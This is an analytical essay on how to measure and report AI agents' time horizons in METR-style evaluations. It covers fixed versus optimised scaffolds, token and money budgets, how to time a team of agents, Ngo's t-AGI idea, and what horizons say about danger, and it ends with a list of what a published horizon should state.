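A different scaffold, a larger budget, a team of agents or ten minutes of a person's advice can each change the length of the tasks a model can finish. A model therefore has many time horizons, though METR's chart shows only one for each model. An evaluator deciding which to publish has three reasonable options. It can run every model in the same simple scaffold, so that the scores can be used to compare models. It can build the strongest system it can around each model, because companies and attackers will do the same. Or it can publish both figures and the gap between them.

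Some of the disagreement comes from loose vocabulary. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, separates properties that people often confuse. The context window, which is the amount of text a model can read at once, belongs to the model. Lasting memory belongs to the system, because a scaffold can keep notes for a model that starts every session blank. The number of steps belongs to the task. A time horizon depends on all three, so it can't belong to a model in the way a context window does.

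It may still be fair to label a score with the model's name if the scaffold makes little difference. In Liu and Han's comparison, switching models changed twice as many outcomes as switching scaffolds. For single agents on tasks of a few hours, then, the score depends mostly on the model.

Chen and colleagues read the literature differently and think scaffold engineering is often the main limit on how long a task an agent can finish. But many of the papers they survey propose a new method, and people who propose a method tend to report the cases where it helped. The survey lists separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's among the field's most important open measurement problems.

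### The same simple scaffold for every model

If two models run in the same scaffold with the same tools and budget, any difference between their scores beyond chance comes from the models, or at least from how well each one works with that scaffold. Keeping the scaffold fixed also makes scores comparable over time. If an evaluator gave each new model the newest software, scores would rise as the software improved, even if the models had stopped improving, and nobody could tell from the scores alone how much of the rise came from the software. A simple scaffold also costs little to run and lets other people repeat the test.

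A fixed scaffold can favor one model over another. Suppose model A has a time horizon of four hours in ReAct and three in Triframe, while model B has three hours in ReAct and four in Triframe. An evaluator that uses only ReAct will rank A higher, and one that uses only Triframe will rank B higher. METR (2026) saw an effect of this kind in preliminary measurements of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, but did not publish its size.

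A scaffold feature that sounds helpful to every model can still favour some of them. One example is a step that asks the model to review its own answer with no outside check. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and then fixed 26.8% of its errors. The strongest of the three models tested answered 94% correctly and fixed only 16.7% of its errors. If neither model changed any right answers to wrong ones, the review would raise GPT-3.5 to about 75% and the stronger model to 95%, shrinking the gap between them from 28 points to 20. These are old models, but a scaffold that corrects the typical mistakes of one generation can easily help the next one less.

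Training also complicates the measurement by moving skills from the scaffold into the model. Chen and colleagues describe MemPO, a method that trains a model to decide which parts of its history to keep and which to summarise. Software outside the model usually does that job. In a bare scaffold, a newer model that has learned to manage its own notes has a much longer horizon than an older model that needs a separate memory program. With a good memory program, the older model might come close. Testing both models in the same bare scaffold correctly shows that the newer one has improved, but it exaggerates how much the length of tasks people can automate has grown.

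Models also learn the habits of particular tools. For one like GPT-5-Codex, the "neutral" scaffold may simply be the unfamiliar one.

A better version of this policy fixes the procedure and lets the software vary. Every model gets the same choice of scaffolds, development tasks and number of engineer-days. METR already works roughly this way, though it has tuned some models far more than others. New scaffolds will still be added over the years and contribute to the measured trend. The evaluator can estimate how much by rerunning a few old models whenever the set of scaffolds changes, as METR did with five models when it moved to Inspect.

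### The strongest system anyone can build

One LessWrong commenter objected that METR's figures rest too heavily on one model working without help in a light scaffold. The commenter used models from several companies for their different strengths, and gave them code prepared for agents and free access to the web. On the day a surprising AI result came out, the commenter reproduced it with about an hour of work and two hours of waiting. The commenter expected to be far less capable with only one model and few resources.

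Part of this objection concerns human help, since the commenter did the hour of work themselves. METR's horizons exclude such help on purpose, and an assisted horizon would measure its effect better than testing with a stronger scaffold would. The rest of the objection stands, because if a system sends some jobs to one company's model and some to another's, its score can't be credited to any single model. The *LADDER* robots, which combined a language model with a separate model for arm movements, already raised this problem.

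Serious users also spend a lot. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, about twice what an engineer earns in eight hours at METR's rate. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000. Testing a model with a small budget and a basic loop will reveal little about what agents are doing inside such a company.

But the search for the strongest system could go on indefinitely, because another scaffold, subagent or ten million tokens might always help. The score would also keep changing after the model's release, as outsiders found better ways to use it. Evaluators can't stop once further tuning adds less than, say, 10%, because METR's suite is too small to detect a 10% gain. They have to stop after a fixed amount of money or working time, so the result is the strongest system they found within that limit.

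Searching for a good scaffold is also expensive. A METR evaluation needs about a thousand runs. If each cost $251, the price of Opus 4.7's 14 hours on gotree, testing one model in one scaffold would cost about $250,000, and testing it in ten would cost $2.5 million.

Trying many scaffolds and publishing the highest score also tends to overstate the time horizon, because the highest score is partly luck. Suppose ten scaffolds are equally good, and chance typically moves each one's measured horizon up or down by a factor of 1.2. The highest of the ten measurements will then be about a third too high. Choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and scoring it on another, as METR does, removes this bias.

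The result would still depend on the tester's skill, so one laboratory's "strongest system" might beat another's because of better engineering rather than a better model. In its NanoGPT test of AI research ability, METR (2026) gave agents continuous access to four multi-GPU servers. The agents ran many experiments, probably wastefully, and experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects that a better scaffold would have cut the cost significantly, but doubts that it would have improved the agents' best results much.

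### Marcus on tools and scaffolds

If recent progress came mainly from software around the models, that would be a strong reason to credit the score to the system. METR's chart can't show how the improvements came about. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, attributes much of the recent advance to code interpreters, verification and scaffolds, and less to making models larger.

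The scaffold part of this claim has little support in METR's data. Claude Code, the scaffold Marcus singles out as a real advance, gave Opus 4.5 no detectable advantage over ReAct. On METR's newer tasks and in the same testing software, GPT-4o had a horizon of 5 minutes and Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes. No scaffold comparison suggests that changing the scaffold could produce a 64-fold difference. Both models could run code, so access to a code interpreter doesn't explain the gap either, although Opus 4.5 may use one far better.

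Marcus's claim about verification has stronger support. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in AI capabilities on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It found none on WeirdML V2, where models have no external tools. The contrast fits Marcus's account, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for WeirdML V2, too little to detect a change reliably.

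Automatic checking during training is also different from a checker in the scaffold. AI companies train models on automatically checked tasks, and what a model learns from them stays with it in any scaffold. Such gains would belong to the model, though they wouldn't show that larger models alone bring progress, which is the view Marcus mainly argues against. To separate these gains from the effect of tools, an evaluator would have to run old and new models on the same tasks with and without the tools.

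### Publishing both figures

The LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* asked why METR shouldn't test each model both in a common scaffold and in the one that works best for it. Doing both would serve readers who need different figures. A forecaster extending a trend wants every model to have had the same help, while a company deciding whether to automate a job wants to know what a well-built system can do.

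A wide gap between a model's results with a simple scaffold and with a better one means that engineers could extend the model's abilities considerably without new training. If the gap narrows from one generation to the next, models may be learning to do what scaffolds used to do for them. There are hints of this on SWE-bench Verified. Compared with a simple scaffold, the best public one multiplied Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds of success by 3.3, while Claude Code multiplied Opus 5.5's odds by only 1.4, an increase that may be due to chance. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because Claude Code wasn't selected as the best public scaffold.

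Both figures have to come from the same tasks, and even then METR's suite could easily miss a real gap of a third between them. Evaluators who don't have the resources for a second full measurement, as many don't, could run the stronger system on a subset of tasks around the model's horizon, where a change in ability shows most clearly, and publish the gap with a wide margin of error.

Publishing both figures is the best of the three policies for a public chart. The common procedure lets readers make comparisons and track trends, and the stronger system's score shows them that the first figure is not a limit. That second score needs a stated cap on effort and spending, or readers can't interpret it. People will probably quote whichever figure suits them, as they already do with the 50% and 80% horizons.

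### How long is a task for a team?

Time horizons are measured in human time whichever system gets the score, but it is less clear which human time to use when a team of agents does the work. Suppose one person finishes a job in 40 hours, while five people working together finish it in ten, for a total of 50 hours of labor. If a team of agents completes half of such jobs, its horizon could be 40 hours (one person's time), ten hours (the group's elapsed time) or 50 hours (the group's total labor).

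A second job helps in choosing between them. It also takes one person 40 hours, but it involves a long chain of faults, each of which appears only after someone has fixed the one before, and five people need 36 hours. In both jobs, assume that only one person can work on some part while the others wait, and that the rest divides evenly. The length of that part, *x*, follows from the times for one person and for five:

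```
x + (40 − x)/5 = 10    gives x = 2.5 hours
x + (40 − x)/5 = 36    gives x = 35 hours
```

| Measure | Job that divides well | Job that divides badly |
|---|---|---|
| One person's hours | 40 | 40 |
| Calendar time for five people | 10 | 36 |
| Total hours for five people | 50 | 180 |
| Part that only one person can work on | 2.5 | 35 |

The hours one person would need for a task are the natural default measure, because they put a team of agents on the same scale as METR's single agents. But this measure doesn't distinguish the two jobs, and it can't be applied to work that nobody could do alone.

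The team's total hours show what the labour would cost, but they include time spent waiting. Ten people would finish the job that divides well in 6.25 hours, for a total of 62.5 hours. Adding people increases this job's total because more of them wait, so a system that completes it would get a longer horizon even though the work is the same.

Calendar time separates the jobs best, as one of Cotra's colleagues has proposed. It only makes sense together with the size of the team.

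In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. The AI has no time limit. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. A one-minute AGI would have to beat experts at tasks like answering questions about a short text, a one-day AGI at reviewing scientific papers, and a one-month AGI at supervising large projects.

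Ngo extends the idea to groups. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people who work together on a task for time *t*. On the job that divides well, one person with ten hours is easy to beat because they would be only a quarter done. Five people with ten hours would have finished, so the system would have to beat their completed work. On the job that divides badly, even five people would not finish in ten hours, so they would be much easier to beat.

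METR's time horizon is based on how long people take to reach a set result, whereas Ngo's standard sets who the people are and how long they have, then compares their results with the system's. Ngo's approach avoids having to decide how long a job takes, but someone has to judge whose work is better. It also covers most cognitive tasks, while METR's suite is mostly software, so a 40-hour horizon on that suite does not make a system a 40-hour AGI.

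A commenter on Ngo's post doubted that the number of hours is a sufficient measure. Summarising a 10,000-page book and developing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month, but an AI might soon be able to write the summary, partly because the reading is easy to divide. The sensor requires someone to build up new concepts week by week. Ngo replied that a good month-long summary also explores a web of connected ideas, and expected AI to take significantly longer to match that than to produce a passable one. They agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but disagreed about how far apart in time those abilities would come. Recording how much of each task only one person can work on would be useful for settling this.

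Timing groups of people would be costly. Even METR's original human times rest on few attempts. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, counts 286 successful attempts for the 97 tasks from HCAST, about three per task, mostly by people recruited through METR staff's professional networks. For the job that divides well, three attempts by teams of five would take 150 hours of work and cost about $21,500 at METR's rate, and that is just one task. One-person hours will therefore have to remain the main yardstick, with team times measured on a small sample of tasks to show how well the work divides.

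### Equal tokens, equal money or equal human time

Ngo sets aside how many copies of an AI run and for how long, expecting that an AI that can do a task will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. Budgets matter more when comparing two systems that can both do some of the work. The table gives an invented example with tasks that take a person eight hours. A single agent runs on a large model that costs $10 per million tokens, and a team runs on a small model that costs $1. The horizons are calculated by assuming that success rates fall with task length as gradually as GPT-5's.

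| Limit per attempt | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens each | 50% success, 8-hour horizon, $50 | 35% success, 3.7-hour horizon, $5 |
| $50 each | 50% success, 8-hour horizon, 5 million tokens | 60% success, 13-hour horizon, 50 million tokens |

The single agent's horizon is more than twice the team's when both use the same number of tokens, but the team's is over 60% longer when both spend the same amount of money. Both comparisons are valid, and they suit different readers. A researcher studying teamwork can use the equal-token comparison to see which system makes better use of the text it reads and writes. A buyer can use the equal-money comparison to choose a system, though the answer can change with the next price cut.

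Token counts can also leave out most of the cost of a run. Experiments accounted for most of the spending in METR's NanoGPT runs, so two agents with the same token budget could have had very different total costs.

METR acknowledges that the time-horizon method doesn't fully specify how much AI agents or people may spend on a task. This matters little if an agent stops improving once it has spent a small fraction of what a person would cost. Redwood Research estimates that running a model on tasks at its 50% horizon costs roughly 3% of what people would charge, a share that has not risen as models improved. An evaluator could therefore often spend 30 times as much on the AI before it cost as much as the person. If an agent kept improving over that range, a score measured at the usual budget would greatly understate what it can do for the price of a person's work.

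Testing at a single budget can mislead, even if the budget is large. METR points to RE-Bench and PaperBench, two tests of AI research skills, in which agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. It compares the agents to apple pickers who can reach only the low branches. They pick quickly at first but then run out, and going round the tree again adds little, whereas a person can keep climbing. Reporting scores at several budgets, rather than a horizon at one, would show whether a system still improves with a larger budget.

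People who steer their agents may be limited most by their own time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot used only one task, so it can't support a general figure. But its design gave both models the same amount of human help, which can't be ensured with ordinary usage records.

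### What a horizon says about danger

The strongest system matters most for judging danger. Kwa and colleagues presented METR's figures as a lower bound, and a determined user may well get more from the same model by spending more or building a better scaffold. Suppose a safety team would worry about a 40-hour horizon and measures 12 hours with a single scaffold. In Lyptus Research's security tests, a larger budget and a second try more than tripled a horizon, and the same gain here would bring the 12 hours close to 40. Greenblatt's 20-fold estimate for large, easily checked software projects would raise it to 240 hours.

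The right allowance depends on the task and the attacker. A criminal with one stolen account can't run the system that a state agency could, so a safety case should specify the money, skill and time it assumes an attacker has. Measurement error also matters. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the data don't support even a claim of "at least 12 hours".

A team of agents that can rebuild large programs may still fail at other long plans, because splitting work and retrying failures lengthens a horizon only if something reveals the failures. Chen and colleagues cite a well-known finding that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. An agent that rates other agents' work may have the same problem if it has no test to run.

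Hackers usually get outside feedback immediately, but a new research direction may take months to prove right or wrong. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind much of the progress in coding and mathematics, is hard to apply to such research. A long time horizon on software tasks should therefore raise concern about hacking sooner than about an AI running a research programme on its own.

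METR's own work supports this caution. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its original study also rated tasks for "messiness", using 16 features that separate its tasks from hard real work. Witkin reports that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the 30% figure is out of date, but the later success rates at OpenAI also varied widely across kinds of research work.

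Witkin argues that the result for messy tasks should have been the headline. That goes too far if the aim is to track progress over time, because clear tasks give a steadier measure. But the messier half of the tasks is more relevant to judging what an agent could do in an unfamiliar, changing environment. None of METR's original tasks involved interacting with other agents, few had serious consequences for a single mistake, and most were set in environments that changed only when the agent acted. An attacker would often face all three difficulties, including defenders who respond.

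### What a published horizon should state

A chart has room for only a short label, but it could still name the system: "Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, one agent, 8 million tokens: 5 hours 20 minutes". The notes beneath it should give the rest:

- the exact model or models and their reasoning settings, and whether the horizon was measured directly. Naam cites a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that infers horizons of 30 to 40 hours from an index of capabilities, without running those models on tasks of that length
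- the scaffold and its version, the tools, any web access, and the number of agents and their roles
- how long engineers spent tuning the set-up, how many set-ups they tried, and whether they chose between them on separate tasks
- the limits on tokens, money and running time per attempt, what the attempts actually cost, and whether the score was still rising at the limit
- how many answers the agent could submit and what it learned after each one
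- any human help, in minutes and in content
- the checker, and how often its verdicts agree with those of a careful person
- the kinds of task, how clear and quick their feedback is, and how well they divide
- whose time sets the task lengths, how well those people knew the work, how many successful attempts lie behind each length, and which lengths are only estimates
- the success rate, the margin of error and the number of runs
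- the horizons from the common procedure and from the strongest system found, on the same tasks
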